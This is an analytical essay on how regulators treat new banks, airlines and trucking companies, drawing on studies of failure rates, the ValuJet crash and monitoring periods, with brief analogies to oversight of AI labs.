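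Imagine a loan with an even chance of gaining $20 million or losing $30 million. It loses $5 million on average, so nobody should make it. But if a bank with $8 million of capital and poor prospects makes the loan and it goes bad, the owners lose only their $8 million and the deposit insurer bears the other $22 million. The owners therefore gain $6 million on average from the gamble. If the same bank also had future profits worth $40 million today, failure would cost its owners $48 million. They would lose $14 million on average, so they would refuse the gamble. The owners of a bank with no valuable future but $32 million of capital would also refuse, because they would bear the whole loss. Extra capital can thus deter such gambles when a bank's charter doesn't promise valuable future profits.

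Keeley used the idea to explain why American banks had become riskier. Deregulation had exposed them to more competition, which reduced the value of their charters. Among large banking companies, he found that those with more valuable charters held more capital and paid less interest on big uninsured deposits, a sign that lenders thought them safer. This correlation comes from large, old firms and may not hold for new banks. New banks earn less than old ones for years, but their founding investors expect profits eventually, so a new bank with excellent prospects may have a lot to lose. The argument supports extra capital for banks with poor prospects, and a bank's age is only a rough guide to its prospects.

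It also implies that each new bank reduces the profits of the banks around it and may tempt them to take more risk, which is awkward for anyone who wants more competition. The argument that each additional AI lab pushes its rivals to test less is similar. In both cases a regulator could make established firms safer by protecting their profits, but customers would pay higher prices.

When a bank fails, its owners can lose their money, and its directors and officers can be sued. According to the FDIC handbook, the agency pursued claims against directors and officers in about a third of failures in the last two banking crises. The threat of a lawsuit gives the people running a bank a reason to be careful even when its capital is nearly gone.

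### How the risk of failure changes with age

*For How Long Are Newly Chartered Banks Financially Fragile?* (DeYoung, 2000), the most careful of these studies, followed 1,664 banks that opened between 1980 and 1985 and 2,047 small established banks in the same local markets. Over 14 years, 23 percent of the new banks failed, compared with 8 percent of the established ones. Other firms bought another 46 percent of the new banks. Using the same markets matters because founders tend to open banks in booming places, and the effect of a regional slump could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the banks' age.

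DeYoung measured the timing of failures with a hazard rate, the chance that a bank fails in a given quarter if it has survived until then. The hazard rate is *h(t) = f(t) / S(t)*, where *f(t)* is the share of the original banks that fail in quarter *t* and *S(t)* is the share that have survived until then. If 1,000 banks open, 800 are still running after five years, and 8 of those fail in the next quarter, the hazard rate for that quarter is 8/800, or 1 percent.

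The failure rate for new banks was close to zero for two years. It stayed below the rate for established banks until the new banks were almost five years old, reached about twice that rate around year nine, and then fell. New banks rarely fail at first because they start with a great deal of capital and almost no bad loans, since few borrowers default in the first months. Early losses then reduce the capital, and rapid growth spreads the rest over more assets. By year three or four, when the extra capital rule lapses, a new bank's capital is no better than an established bank's, its loans have begun to go bad, and its profits still lag.

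The model behind these curves first estimates what share of each group will ever fail: between 27 and 30 percent of new banks and about 11 percent of established ones. It then estimates how those failures are spread over time. The peak rates, 10 percent a quarter for new banks and 5 percent for established ones, therefore apply only to banks that will eventually fail. Combining the two steps, by rough arithmetic from the published estimates, gives a risk in the ninth year of about 0.8 percent a quarter for all new banks and 0.2 percent for all established ones. On this combined measure, new banks become the riskier group after a little over three years, rather than nearly five.

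When a bank opened mattered as much as its age. The 394 banks that opened in 1980 and 1981 did no worse than small established banks, and their hazard rate peaked at about 5 percent. For the 653 that opened in 1984 and 1985, the peak was 14 percent. American bank failures peaked in 1988 and 1989, when the older group had had about seven years to build up profits but the younger group's starting capital was just running down. A bank that opens shortly before a downturn stays fragile for longer, and neither founders nor regulators can know in advance when a downturn will come.

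DeYoung also tested three policies, including the extra capital rule that regulators had introduced after the failures of the late 1980s. He found that new banks with little capital at the end of their first year were more likely to fail eventually, while the same was not true of established banks, and he took this as support for the rule. The finding is suggestive, but better founders may also find it easier to raise money, so capital may partly be a sign of their quality.

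The second policy concerned who could open a bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, left the number of banks in an area to the market. Many states turned founders away if they thought the area already had enough. DeYoung found no significant difference in failure rates between new banks with national charters and those with state charters, so the states' stricter test seems to have kept out competitors without making the entrants safer. But the states were judging whether customers needed another bank, and a test of the founders' competence might do better.

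The third was a ban in some states on buying a new bank during its first few years, meant to discourage speculators. New banks in those states failed more often, probably because stronger banks could not take over weak ones.

### Failures under the 8 percent rule

The banks in DeYoung's study opened before the extra capital rule, while those in Lee and Yom's opened under it. Of the 1,042 community banks founded between 2000 and 2008, 133 (12.8 percent) had failed by September 2014, compared with 4.9 percent of small established banks. New banks failed at about 2.6 times the rate of established ones, compared with 2.9 times in DeYoung's sample. The comparison is loose because the two studies cover different crises and choose their established banks differently, but it shows no sign that the rule closed the gap.

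Some of the gap reflects geography. Georgia and Florida together had 65 of the 133 failures, and Lee and Yom's established banks were urban but did not have to be in the same markets as the new banks. A better-matched comparison might show a smaller difference.

The failed banks had lasted more than seven years on average, so the typical one closed long after its extra duties had ended. Five years before closing, they had been earning more than the banks that went on to survive, which would have reassured an examiner who judged them by profits. They differed from the survivors in lending heavily to builders and property developers. Once Lee and Yom took account of the banks' general financial health, this was the only type of lending that clearly raised the risk of failure. The finding is a reason to supervise a new bank's business plan as well as its capital, but only if the supervision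 continues while the risky loans build up.

DeVaughn and Leary also found more failures once the strictest early rules lapsed. There are at least two possible explanations. Strict rules may keep managers from learning to handle risk for themselves, so that they make their first serious mistakes after close supervision ends. In that case, regulators should loosen the limits gradually. Or the rules may only postpone the failure of weak banks, in which case regulators should close or sell those banks sooner. Either way, suddenly returning a bank to ordinary treatment three years after it opens looks like a mistake.

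### Three years, seven years, three years

Regulators have changed how long they treat a bank as new. In 2009 the FDIC extended the period from three years to seven for the state banks it supervises, because so many banks under eight years old were failing. In April 2016 it announced plans to return to three years, as American Banker reported, and it did so that year. The Federal Reserve used five years until 2020, when it also switched to three.

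The longer period led founders to worry that they had to raise enough money before opening to keep the ratio at 8 percent for seven years. In 2014 the FDIC clarified in a set of questions and answers that starting capital needed to cover only the first three years. Covering all seven would take much more capital. If the bank in the table grew by 10 percent a year after year three, it would have about $586 million of assets in year seven and need $47 million of capital to stay at 8 percent.

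Jones and colleagues tested whether the current three-year period is the right length. Using American bank data from 1995 to 2018, they trained a statistical model to tell banks up to three years old from banks at least 14 years old by their capital, loans, earnings, funding and growth. They then used the model to estimate how likely banks of every age were to be new, based on their finances alone. They separately calculated a dividing line of 42 percent between new and established banks. Almost all banks in their second year looked new. Banks in their third year varied widely, with the typical bank at 60 percent and the middle half between 22 and 93 percent. After three years most looked established, and the researchers concluded that the current period is about right.

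The model classified nearly 99 percent of cases correctly, but new banks are so rare that a model which called every bank established would also score well. A more serious problem is that a bank can look established before it is safe. A high capital ratio is one of the things that makes a bank look new. When that ratio falls to the ordinary level, the model classifies the bank as mature, yet in DeYoung's data this is when the danger begins. The Kansas City study shows when a new bank's accounts start to resemble an old one's, but not when the bank stops being more likely to fail, which DeYoung's results suggest takes closer to seven years or more.

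A fixed period may be the wrong tool. The Kansas City study found that some banks matured in under three years while others took much longer, and suggested that regulators look at performance as well as age. A bank would then leave the stricter regime once it had shown steady profits and managed growth, however old it was. But high profits can also come from risks that have not yet caused losses, as the failed property lenders showed.

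### Why founders stopped opening banks

American authorities issued 3,870 new bank charters between 1985 and 2009, about 155 a year. Some years later, Banking Exchange counted only five new banks since October 2009. Did the seven-year rule cause the decline?

Low interest rates are one explanation for the lack of new banks between 2009 and 2016. Small new banks depend heavily on the difference between what they charge borrowers and what they pay depositors. When rates are near zero, banks charge borrowers less but cannot pay depositors much less, so that margin narrows. Jones and colleagues found that the number of charters had largely risen and fallen with the Federal Reserve's main interest rate since 1985. The law firm Vedder Price also blames low rates in *Phoenix Rising*.

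The other explanation is regulation. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad tightening of financial rules, in 2010. By the FDIC's count, small banks faced 157 substantive rule changes between 2008 and 2019, or one every 28 days. New banks also had the longer monitoring period. According to National Law Review, critics attacked the FDIC for approving so many banks that failed, which may have made its officials reluctant to approve more.

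These causes are hard to separate because they arrived within about two years of each other, but the seven-year rule alone probably cannot explain the collapse. It applied only to state banks outside the Federal Reserve System, which made up about three-quarters of the new banks in Lee and Yom's study. The other kinds numbered roughly 27 a year. If the rule had been the main obstacle, founders could have applied for national charters instead. Hardly anyone did, which suggests that something affected every kind of new bank. Low interest rates could have done so, and so could a cautious FDIC, since new banks need its insurance whatever their charter. The return to three years did not bring founders back in large numbers either. In 2022 Jones and colleagues were still writing about a dearth of new charters.

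US policymakers now worry that too few banks are being founded. On 10 August 2026, the FDIC announced that it would split its approval of deposit insurance applications into two stages, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *FDIC announces updated process for deposit insurance applications* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *FDIC Announces New Deposit Insurance Application Process* lists what founders need for the first stage: a business plan, financial projections, details of the owners and a description of how they will raise their capital. According to American Banker, those who apply after 15 August and meet the first-stage requirements will get contingent approval within 120 days, and a final decision within a year of sending the remaining documents. They can use the contingent approval to seek investment before the final decision.

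The new process doesn't change how much capital a new bank needs, but the House's bill would phase in the requirement over the bank's first three years. New banks rarely fail in those years because they start with so much capital. Supporters of the bill can cite the low failure rate, but a phase-in could bring forward the period when failures are more common.

### Should regulators prevent every failure?

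*Birth, growth, and life or death of newly chartered banks* (DeYoung, 1999), an earlier study of 303 banks from 1985, argued against requiring new banks to hold so much capital that almost none would fail. The failure of a small bank does relatively little harm to society, and at some point higher requirements would discourage investors from founding banks. Customers would then lose the competition that new banks bring.

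Later figures mostly support him. Lee and Yom put the cost of the 133 new-bank failures they studied at $8.9 billion. These banks made up 27 percent of all bank failures between 2008 and 2015 but only 14 percent of the cost. One large lender, IndyMac, cost more than $12 billion by itself. In September 2015, 634 of the new banks were still operating, with $214 billion of loans outstanding. Some of that lending would have happened without them, so the loan total overstates their benefit, but the benefit still seems to outweigh the cost.

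Extra capital can do little once a bank is in serious trouble. In the same figures, the average failure cost about $67 million, or 31 percent of the average failed bank's $216 million in assets. Doubling the minimum from 4 to 8 percent would have added less than $9 million of owners' money, which would have covered only about an eighth of the loss even if all of it had lasted until the bank failed. A capital rule of this size works mainly by making owners more careful and giving supervisors time to step in.

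DeYoung's argument depends on small banks doing little damage when they fail. Depositors and their insurer can lose no more than the bank owes, so a regulator can tolerate failures among small banks while watching the large ones closely. The harm a frontier AI model can do is not limited in this way by the size of the company that trained it, so the case for letting new banks fail does not apply to AI labs.

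### Britain: permission before the bank is ready

New banks in Britain often faced automatic additions to their capital requirements because they were new. Britain ended these additions in 2013, after a joint review by the Bank of England and the financial regulator of the time. The review also addressed investors' reluctance to pay for a bank's staff and computer systems before it had a licence, which regulators were reluctant to grant until both were in place.

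The solution was mobilisation, an optional stage in which a bank has its licence but may hold no more than £50,000 of deposits in total. Under the Bank of England's March 2026 guidance, the stage should last no more than 12 months. The bank uses the time to raise the rest of its money, hire staff and finish its systems. It must apply to lift the cap at least three months before the deadline, which leaves about nine months for the work.

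| | To enter mobilisation | To leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Business plan | Complete | Complete |
| Capital | Enough for a requirement that is usually lower | Enough for the full requirement |
| Leadership | Chair, chief executive and one other executive | All key senior managers, and usually at least two independent directors |
| Risk controls | Nearly final | Complete |
| Computer systems | An outline of how the bank will build and test them | Complete |
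| Policies and procedures | Planned | Complete |
| Plans for trouble | Nearly final recovery plan | Complete recovery plan and a credible analysis of how to close while solvent |

The Bank of England warns founders not to start work during mobilisation that they should already have under way. A bank that substantially changes its strategy in this period may have to apply again. Every bank in mobilisation has to send progress reports and monthly board papers, and none may fund its own setup with the money it holds to meet its capital requirement. A bank that isn't ready in time can lose its licence.

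The deposit cap makes this leniency safe. A bank with untested software and half its managers not yet hired might be badly run, but it could lose only £50,000 of its customers' money. The regulator can therefore inspect what the founders have built instead of predicting how good the finished bank will be. American regulators have to decide on a full licence from plans, capital and reputations. The FDIC's new contingent approval helps founders with the same financing problem, but it does not let them run a small bank first. A similar stage for an AI lab would need an equally simple measure of how much harm the lab could do.

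### After the cap comes off

Once a British bank leaves mobilisation, it can grow, and its supervisors expect more of it each year. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out these expectations in *Non-systemic UK banks* (2025), the version of its policy that takes effect on 1 January 2027. At the start, the business model and risk controls are untested, and most new banks lose money. By year three, the bank should have adjusted both based on experience and have a believable route to profit. By year five, it should have mature controls, realistic forecasts and, normally, a board with a majority of independent directors.

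Capital requirements follow the same path. On top of its basic requirement, a new bank holds a buffer equal to its next six months of operating expenses, so a bank that spends £2 million a month would need £12 million. For small domestic banks, the buffer must also be at least 3.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. If this bank had £200 million of risk-weighted assets, that minimum would be £7 million, so the £12 million would apply. The bank must also open with enough capital to carry out its plan for 12 months without using the buffer. By year five, or earlier if it becomes profitable, it moves to a buffer based on how much it would lose in a severe recession, as established banks do.

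The American rule ties a new bank's capital to its assets, while the British buffer is based on its running costs. Which is better depends on what is likely to go wrong. A young bank that has made few loans is more likely to run out of its investors' money than to suffer a wave of defaults, and a buffer covering six months of expenses gives it time to find new investors or close. That buffer could be far too small for a bank that grows quickly through property lending, as many of the banks that failed in Georgia did. Britain addresses this by later moving the bank to a stress test, so much depends on whether that happens before the loans turn bad.

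British supervisors openly expect some banks to fail. The Prudential Regulation Authority's stated aim is to make sure that banks can leave the market in an orderly way, and it considers the failure of a very young bank unlikely to disturb the financial system. Every new bank must therefore have a wind-down plan. The board approves preparations for a solvent exit, in which the bank stops doing business and repays its depositors while it still has the money. The bank must also show how the authorities could close it in an orderly way if the solvent exit fails. DeYoung's finding that weak banks did worse in American states that blocked the sale of new banks lends this approach some support. But a plan helps only if the owners act on it early, and owners with little left to lose have reason to wait.

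The Prudential Regulation Authority considers mobilisation a success because it has helped a number of banks to get licences, but this measures entry, not safety. Assessing safety would require comparing failures among banks that used mobilisation with failures among those that did not. That comparison would be difficult to interpret, because founders with plenty of money can skip the stage, leaving it to those with less.

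Supervisors report that new banks often underestimate how long mobilisation will take, especially building and testing computer systems. After getting their full licence, many concentrate on growth and let their controls fall behind, then have to spend heavily to catch up. Supervisors also found that new banks plan too little for bad outcomes, including their own closure. A bank can show during mobilisation that it has built its systems, but with £50,000 of deposits it gets almost no practice in running them at full scale.

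## New airlines and the ValuJet crash

A new British bank can finish building its systems with almost no customers at risk, but a new American airline must first fly its aircraft without paying passengers while inspectors watch. ValuJet, a low-fare airline in Atlanta, passed that test in 1993 with two jets. It had 52 by May 1996, when one crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. Regulators have since argued about whether to watch an airline closely because it is new or because it is growing fast.

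### What an airline must show before its first flight

An American airline needs two approvals. The Department of Transportation decides whether the applicant has competent managers and enough money, and is willing to comply with the rules, according to *Aviation Safety* (1996), a study by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an agency within the department, decides whether the airline can operate safely.

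The department normally expects a new airline to have enough money to cover its start-up costs plus three months of ordinary expenses, assuming it earns nothing. This resembles the six-month buffer for new British banks, except that the airline may spend the money once it is flying. Officials also look at past violations and accidents involving the company and its managers to judge whether the airline is likely to follow the rules.

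The FAA certifies new airlines in stages. The applicant first submits its manuals, training programmes and maintenance plans, and inspectors check them against the regulations. Inspectors then watch the company train crews, maintain aircraft and fly demonstration flights. The rules require 50 hours of these flights in a type of aircraft that airlines already use and 100 hours in one new to airline service, although the FAA can accept fewer. An airline that passes receives a certificate and "operations specifications", which state what it may do.

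Demonstration flights are better evidence than a business plan because inspectors see the airline at work. But they see it only at its starting size, so ValuJet's flights could not show how its managers would cope with 26 times as many aircraft.

### ValuJet from 1993 to 1996

ValuJet began flying on 26 October 1993, with eight flights a day between Atlanta and three cities in Florida. Five months later it had 10 aircraft and 70 daily flights, and by the end of 1994 it had 22 aircraft and 124 daily flights. These figures come from *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), the crash report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines.

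A senior vice president who joined in June 1994 told investigators that he had found "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth", including poor maintenance records. In early 1995 he and the company's president agreed to limit expansion to 18 to 21 aircraft a year, which would still almost double the airline's fleet of 22 within twelve months.

GAO reported that the FAA's own inspectors found 35 violations at ValuJet in October 1994. The FAA fined the airline $8,500 for the two most serious: flying with broken cargo door locks, and making more than 140 flights in an aircraft with a leaking hydraulic line. Another detailed inspection in September 1995 found 58 violations. By then ValuJet was training about 40 pilots a month, and the FAA inspector responsible for its flight operations had one assistant. He later testified that the airline was meeting its requirements and that he "had no right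 to step in and request that they be slowed."

The manager of the FAA's Atlanta office asked for more inspectors. His superiors refused because a staffing formula that ignored an airline's growth suggested the office already had enough. In a report of 14 February 1996, maintenance specialists at FAA headquarters recommended considering immediate recertification of ValuJet. Some of their concerns reached the Atlanta office, but it did not receive the report itself until after the crash.

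Later that month the FAA's Atlanta office began a 120-day special inspection. On 29 February it told ValuJet that the airline seemed to have no structure for handling its rapid growth. It also stopped the airline's expansion by limiting its operations specifications to its existing aircraft and airports.

Ten weeks later, on 11 May, Flight 592 caught fire shortly after leaving Miami. SabreTech, a repair company, had removed old oxygen generators from three jets that ValuJet had recently bought. These generators supply passengers' emergency masks through a chemical reaction that gives off intense heat. SabreTech's mechanics did not fit the required safety caps, though they signed cards saying they had done the work. A stock clerk, who had not been told what the generators were, packed them for Atlanta, and ValuJet loaded them as cargo. At least one went off, and the fire brought the aircraft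 down about ten minutes after take-off.

ValuJet stopped flying on 18 June under an agreement with the FAA and paid $2 million towards the cost of the investigation. The FAA returned ValuJet's certificate in August, after the airline revised its maintenance programme and retrained its pilots. ValuJet resumed flights on 30 September with permission to fly up to nine aircraft and then six more, in total less than a third of its former fleet.

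### Newness, growth, contractors and inspectors

The NTSB blamed SabreTech for preparing the generators improperly, ValuJet for failing to oversee its maintenance contractors, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. The NTSB did not mention ValuJet's age or growth in its formal statement of causes.

The evidence that ValuJet's newness was to blame for the crash is weak. The pilots had the required training, and investigators found that they and the ramp workers had acted reasonably in accepting the cargo. The repair station that made the fatal mistakes had held an FAA certificate since 1969, though under other owners until 1995. Older airlines used the same type of cargo hold. In 1988 the NTSB had recommended fire detection and extinguishing systems for such holds, and it concluded that Flight 592 would probably not have crashed if the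 FAA had required them.

ValuJet's growth is a better explanation for the crash, though an indirect one. The NTSB found that the airline had outgrown its ability to oversee maintenance by the time the FAA stopped its expansion. The generators also came from aircraft that ValuJet had bought to grow. An airline adding one or two jets a year might have noticed that nobody had ordered safety caps for them.

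Outsourcing contributed most directly to the crash. ValuJet had no facilities for heavy maintenance and contracted work out to 21 companies. SabreTech in turn relied on temporary staff, who made up three-quarters of the 587 people who worked on the three jets. ValuJet audited SabreTech in February 1996 and found several problems, but had received no written answer by the time of the crash. Its next audit was not due until 1998. ValuJet had three representatives on site, two of them contractors themselves, and none discovered that the caps were missing.

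FAA inspectors carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet in about two and a half years, yet the inspector responsible for overseeing its maintenance never completed one at SabreTech. The FAA official who oversaw SabreTech also oversaw 30 other certificate holders. The number of inspections was therefore a poor guide to how well the FAA understood the airline.

These causes cannot be fully separated. A start-up often hires contractors because it has no hangars, and fast growth makes both the contractors and the inspectors harder to manage. But a stricter entry test in 1993 would probably not have prevented the crash, because most of the problems developed later. More starting capital would not have helped much either, since ValuJet was highly profitable in 1995.

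### Are new airlines more dangerous?

One crash cannot show whether new airlines in general are less safe. People had worried that they might be since 1978, when Congress deregulated the industry and made it much easier to enter. In *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, Oster and Zorn describe a fear that the new jet airlines lacked the experience of the old ones.

GAO compared 79 airlines in their first five years with 203 established ones, using data from 1990 to 1994. Twenty airlines appear in both groups because they passed the five-year mark during those years. GAO counted accidents, which involve death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft; incidents, which are less serious events such as engine malfunctions; and FAA enforcement actions, which range from warning letters to the loss of a certificate.

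| Year of operation | Departures | Accidents | Incidents per 100,000 departures | Enforcement actions per 100,000 departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 223,661 | 1 | 5.4 | 16.1 |
| Second | 444,170 | 2 | 9.5 | 26.1 |
| Third | 536,483 | 4 | 10.8 | 16.2 |
| Fourth | 392,231 | 4 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Fifth | 565,094 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| All new airlines | 2,161,639 | 13 | 8.1 | 14.8 |
| Established airlines | 50,483,336 | 180 | 5.4 | 7.3 |

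New airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 0.36 for established ones. Part of that gap arose because most of the new airlines' departures were on commuter airlines, which generally had smaller aircraft and, among established airlines, had more accidents per departure than airlines with large aircraft. New commuter airlines had a rate of 0.48, and established ones 0.46. If new airlines had matched the established rate in each category, they would have had between nine and ten accidents. They had 13, and chance alone would produce a total at least that high about one time in six.

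The difference was wider among airlines with large aircraft, where new airlines had 1.35 accidents per 100,000 departures and established ones had 0.30. The rate for new airlines is based on only four accidents. If their underlying rate were the same as that of established airlines, four or more accidents would occur by chance only about once in 75 times, but checking several subgroups makes it more likely that one will show a striking difference.

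The incident figures are more informative because there were 176 incidents at new airlines. The incident rate began at the established average, doubled by the third year and returned almost to where it started by the fifth. The fall after year three may be partly because weak airlines closed. More than half of the new airlines had no incidents at all. New banks also have few problems at first and more later, though their problems take longer to appear.

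New large airlines had eight times the rate of enforcement actions of established ones, but the FAA also inspected them about three times as often per departure. By rough arithmetic, they faced 1.3 actions per 100 inspections, compared with 0.5 for established large airlines, so more frequent inspections explain some but not all of the gap. Ten of the 29 new large airlines accounted for three-quarters of the actions.

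The Department of Transportation objected that the new airlines had too few flights for a fair comparison. GAO replied that it had counted every event instead of taking a sample. Its count shows what happened between 1990 and 1994, but 13 accidents are still weak evidence about how safe the next new airline will be.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

*Airline Safety* (1989), by Arnold Barnett of MIT and Mary Higgins, a Pentagon analyst, found a much larger difference. They measured a passenger's risk of dying on a flight. On the large airlines that predated deregulation, the risk was about one in 11 million between 1977 and 1986. For the new jet airlines as a group, the risk was 12 times that of the old airlines between 1979 and 1986, even though most of the new airlines had no deaths.

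Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler, professors at Berkeley, also compared new entrants with established carriers in 1989, but found no statistically significant difference in safety. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, cites their work and other research to argue that flying became safer after deregulation.

Both results can be right. A few fatal crashes determine the death risk for a group of small airlines, so that risk can rise twelvefold while most of the airlines have perfect records. Accident counts include less serious events, such as a passenger's broken bone, and can make the two groups look more alike. "No statistically significant difference" means only that the data could not rule out chance, and with so few flights even a doubled risk might go undetected. Flying could still become safer overall, because established airlines carried most passengers and could improve enough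 to outweigh the newcomers' worse record.

Together, the studies make it likely that some new airlines were more dangerous than established ones, but an airline's age was a poor way to identify the dangerous ones. This is a much stronger argument for inspecting new airlines more closely than for keeping them out.

### What the FAA changed

GAO reported in 1987 that in the decade after deregulation the FAA had cut its inspection force and prioritized certifying new airlines over inspecting existing ones. Entry tests take inspectors' time, so a regulator with a fixed staff that makes them stricter may have less time to supervise firms after entry.

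Before the ValuJet crash, the FAA had not instructed its inspectors to treat new airlines differently. ValuJet had 40 percent more incidents per departure than the average new large airline through 1994, but received about a third as many inspections per departure. In September 1996 an FAA review recommended extra surveillance of every new airline for at least its first five years, and periodic checks of its managers and finances. The FAA also began requiring airlines to audit new contractors for major maintenance and get an inspector's approval before using them. In 1998 it required all airlines, old and new, to have fire detection and suppression in the type of hold where the generators had burned.

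The surveillance reforms took longer to put into practice. The FAA introduced a new inspection system in 1998, starting with the largest airlines. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1999) judged the system promising but said it needed fixes. In 2005 the FAA was still inspecting other passenger airlines under an older programme of set inspections. A second programme, which GAO praised, added inspections where data suggested a risk.

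The FAA now uses one system, the Safety Assurance System, for airlines of every age. Inspectors set their priorities by assessed risk, and they consider rapid growth or shrinkage a possible sign of risk. Airlines must also run a formal programme to find and reduce their own risks, and a new airline must have one before it can be certificated. The Transportation Department reviews an airline's fitness again if it plans a substantial change, such as moving from charter to scheduled flights. But the rule's examples mostly concern new kinds of flying, so an airline that only adds more of the same jets, as ValuJet did, may not trigger a review.

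### Age or speed of growth?

The FAA's 1996 review favoured using an airline's age to trigger closer inspection. The NTSB later recommended basing closer inspection on rapid growth, change, complexity and accident history, after investigating a Tower Air jumbo jet that ran off a runway in New York in December 1995. Tower Air had been flying for more than a decade, so a rule covering only an airline's first five years would have missed it.

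FAA officials also pointed to growth, telling GAO that new airlines' fleets may expand faster than the companies can train staff and maintain aircraft. This theory fits the incident figures better than simple inexperience does, because inexperience should do most harm in the first year. But GAO did not measure how fast each airline grew. A proper test would compare fast-growing and slow-growing airlines of the same age.

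A rule based on an airline's age is easier to administer than one based on growth, because everyone knows when an airline began. Trucking regulators use a fixed monitoring period for new firms for much the same reason. A growth rule needs a threshold, and percentages can mislead for small firms. An airline that goes from two aircraft to four has doubled in size but may still be easy to manage. The FAA could combine a percentage with a minimum number of aircraft. If it had reviewed any airline that grew by half and added at least five aircraft within a year, it would have reviewed ValuJet by March 1994, almost two years before it stopped the airline's growth.

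Either rule would have covered ValuJet, which was both new and growing quickly. FAA inspectors lacked a clear power to slow it down. A better rule would let an airline add aircraft in stages, and require proof before each stage that its training, maintenance and oversight of contractors had kept up. The FAA did something like this when it let ValuJet return with nine aircraft, and it could have set similar limits in 1993. The drawback of such limits is that they protect established airlines from cheaper competitors, so the FAA would have to decide quickly whether each stage was complete.

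Staged limits can apply to old firms too. In 2024, after a series of incidents at the more than ninety-year-old United Airlines, the FAA held up some approvals for the airline's new aircraft and routes for about two months. For AI labs, the equivalent of adding aircraft would be adding computing power, which can happen very quickly, as xAI has shown. A monitoring period based only on a lab's age could end just before its largest expansion.

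## New trucking companies and the 18-month monitoring period

A new American trucking company can usually start work months before its main inspection, whereas a new bank or airline has to satisfy regulators before it opens. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses that cross state lines, has run the New Entrant Safety Assurance Program since 2003. The program monitors each new company, or carrier, for 18 months. It handles tens of thousands of entrants a year, including some that broke the rules before and have registered again under new names.

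### Registration first, audit later

To register, a company gives FMCSA its name, officers, address, phone number and tax number. It receives a USDOT number, which officials use to track its safety record. According to GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a private carrier, such as the trucking arm of a retail chain, may begin driving as soon as it has the number. A for-hire carrier, which sells transport to others, also needs operating authority, which cost $300 to apply for at the time of the study.

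During the next 18 months, FMCSA collects roadside inspection results and crash reports. An auditor should also check the company's records within its first 12 months of operation. The audit covers drivers' qualifications and hours, vehicle maintenance, the accident register, and drug and alcohol testing. Under FMCSA's *New Entrant Safety Assurance Process* (2008), a company automatically fails if it breaks any one of 16 regulations. Violations include having no drug and alcohol testing programme and using a driver known to have an alcohol level of 0.04 or more. J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, notes that using such a driver once is enough to fail.

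A company that fails its safety audit can keep driving while it prepares a response. It has 45 to 60 days to submit an acceptable plan for fixing the problems or ask for a review. If it does neither, FMCSA revokes its registration. A company that passes and has no outstanding order against it loses its "new entrant" label after 18 months.

Checking companies after they start operating makes more sense for trucking companies than for banks or airlines. About 66,000 carriers applied in 2010, too many for officials to examine each one in depth, and 80 percent of carriers had six vehicles or fewer. Fatal crashes involving large trucks killed an average of 1.13 people each in 2009, so one bad company usually does limited damage before an inspector reaches it. Together, these crashes still killed 3,380 people that year.

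### Many companies never get the audit

FMCSA and the states carried out almost 33,000 audits in fiscal year 2010, about half the number of applicants, although thousands of applicants leave the industry soon after applying. Land Line's *Trucking groups want Congress, FMCSA to crack down on bad actors* (2026) reports on a letter to Congress from two trade associations. According to FMCSA data cited in the letter, audits routinely covered less than a quarter of the carriers enrolled in the programme, and only 58.5 percent of those audits were on time.

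The first figure may overstate the problem. Each carrier stays enrolled for 18 months, so even if every carrier had one audit, a year's audits would cover only about two-thirds of those enrolled at any moment. If the associations compared a year's audits with the number of carriers enrolled, somewhat under 40 percent of carriers get an audit. The associations also represent existing truckers, who benefit when fewer competitors enter. Even so, many new companies evidently finish their monitoring period without the audit that is supposed to be its main part.

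GAO found that FMCSA had ordered about 11 percent of new applicants from 2005 to 2010 out of service for safety violations by the end of 2010. GAO did not report how many carriers failed the audit, and the 11 percent figure is not the failure rate because FMCSA can also issue such orders outside the audit.

### Do new carriers crash more?

Studies agree that new carriers break more rules, but they disagree about crashes. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Study shows safety learning curve for new carriers* describes three of them. A 1988 study found that new carriers generally had higher crash rates than experienced ones and were less likely to comply with safety regulations. A 1998 federal study found that carriers with less than two years of experience had far more violations than older ones, and that violations declined steadily with experience, but it found no link between a carrier's age and its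 accident rate. A later FMCSA study did find a link. By 2010 the Department of Transportation was describing new carriers' crash rate as significantly higher, according to Heavy Duty Trucking (2010).

None of these comparisons can show that inexperience causes crashes, because new carriers are mostly tiny and may take different work or drive older trucks. The steady decline in violations could mean that managers learn, as the phrase "learning curve" implies, or that the worst companies close, as with airlines. Researchers would need to follow the same companies over time to tell these explanations apart.

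Small fleets also make it hard to judge any single company. In *Motor Carrier Safety*, GAO testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Fleming (2015) examined the scores that FMCSA calculates from inspections, violations and crashes. About two-thirds of carriers had fewer than four vehicles, and many of these carriers were rarely inspected. If inspectors stop a one-truck company twice in 18 months and find one violation, its violation rate is 50 percent. If they had missed it, the rate would be zero. Most of the carriers that FMCSA rated as the highest risks did not later crash in the period GAO studied. Of 754 regulations, only two had enough data to establish a substantial and statistically reliable relationship with crash risk.

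A clean record after 18 months is therefore weak evidence that a small carrier is safe. A longer period would help, but a one-truck company might take many years to produce enough data.

### Does the programme prevent crashes?

The available evaluations test only related questions. Between 2005 and 2012, FMCSA tried two successive training and testing courses on new carriers in Montana and measured their safety performance against a comparison group. According to FMCSA's *Effectiveness of Fostering Safety Culture in Motor Carriers*, the aim was to learn whether early training makes a significant difference to safety, including crash rates. Training was worth trying because 99 percent of new entrants had fewer than 15 vehicles and were too small to employ a safety professional. A fall in crashes would show that training owners works, but it would not show whether auditing them does.

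*The New Entrant Safety Review Report to Congress* also describes an FMCSA test of remote audits against the ordinary programme. FMCSA excluded companies that carried passengers or hazardous materials and those with a known safety issue. The test can show whether a remote audit is a good substitute for a visit, but not whether either is better than no audit.

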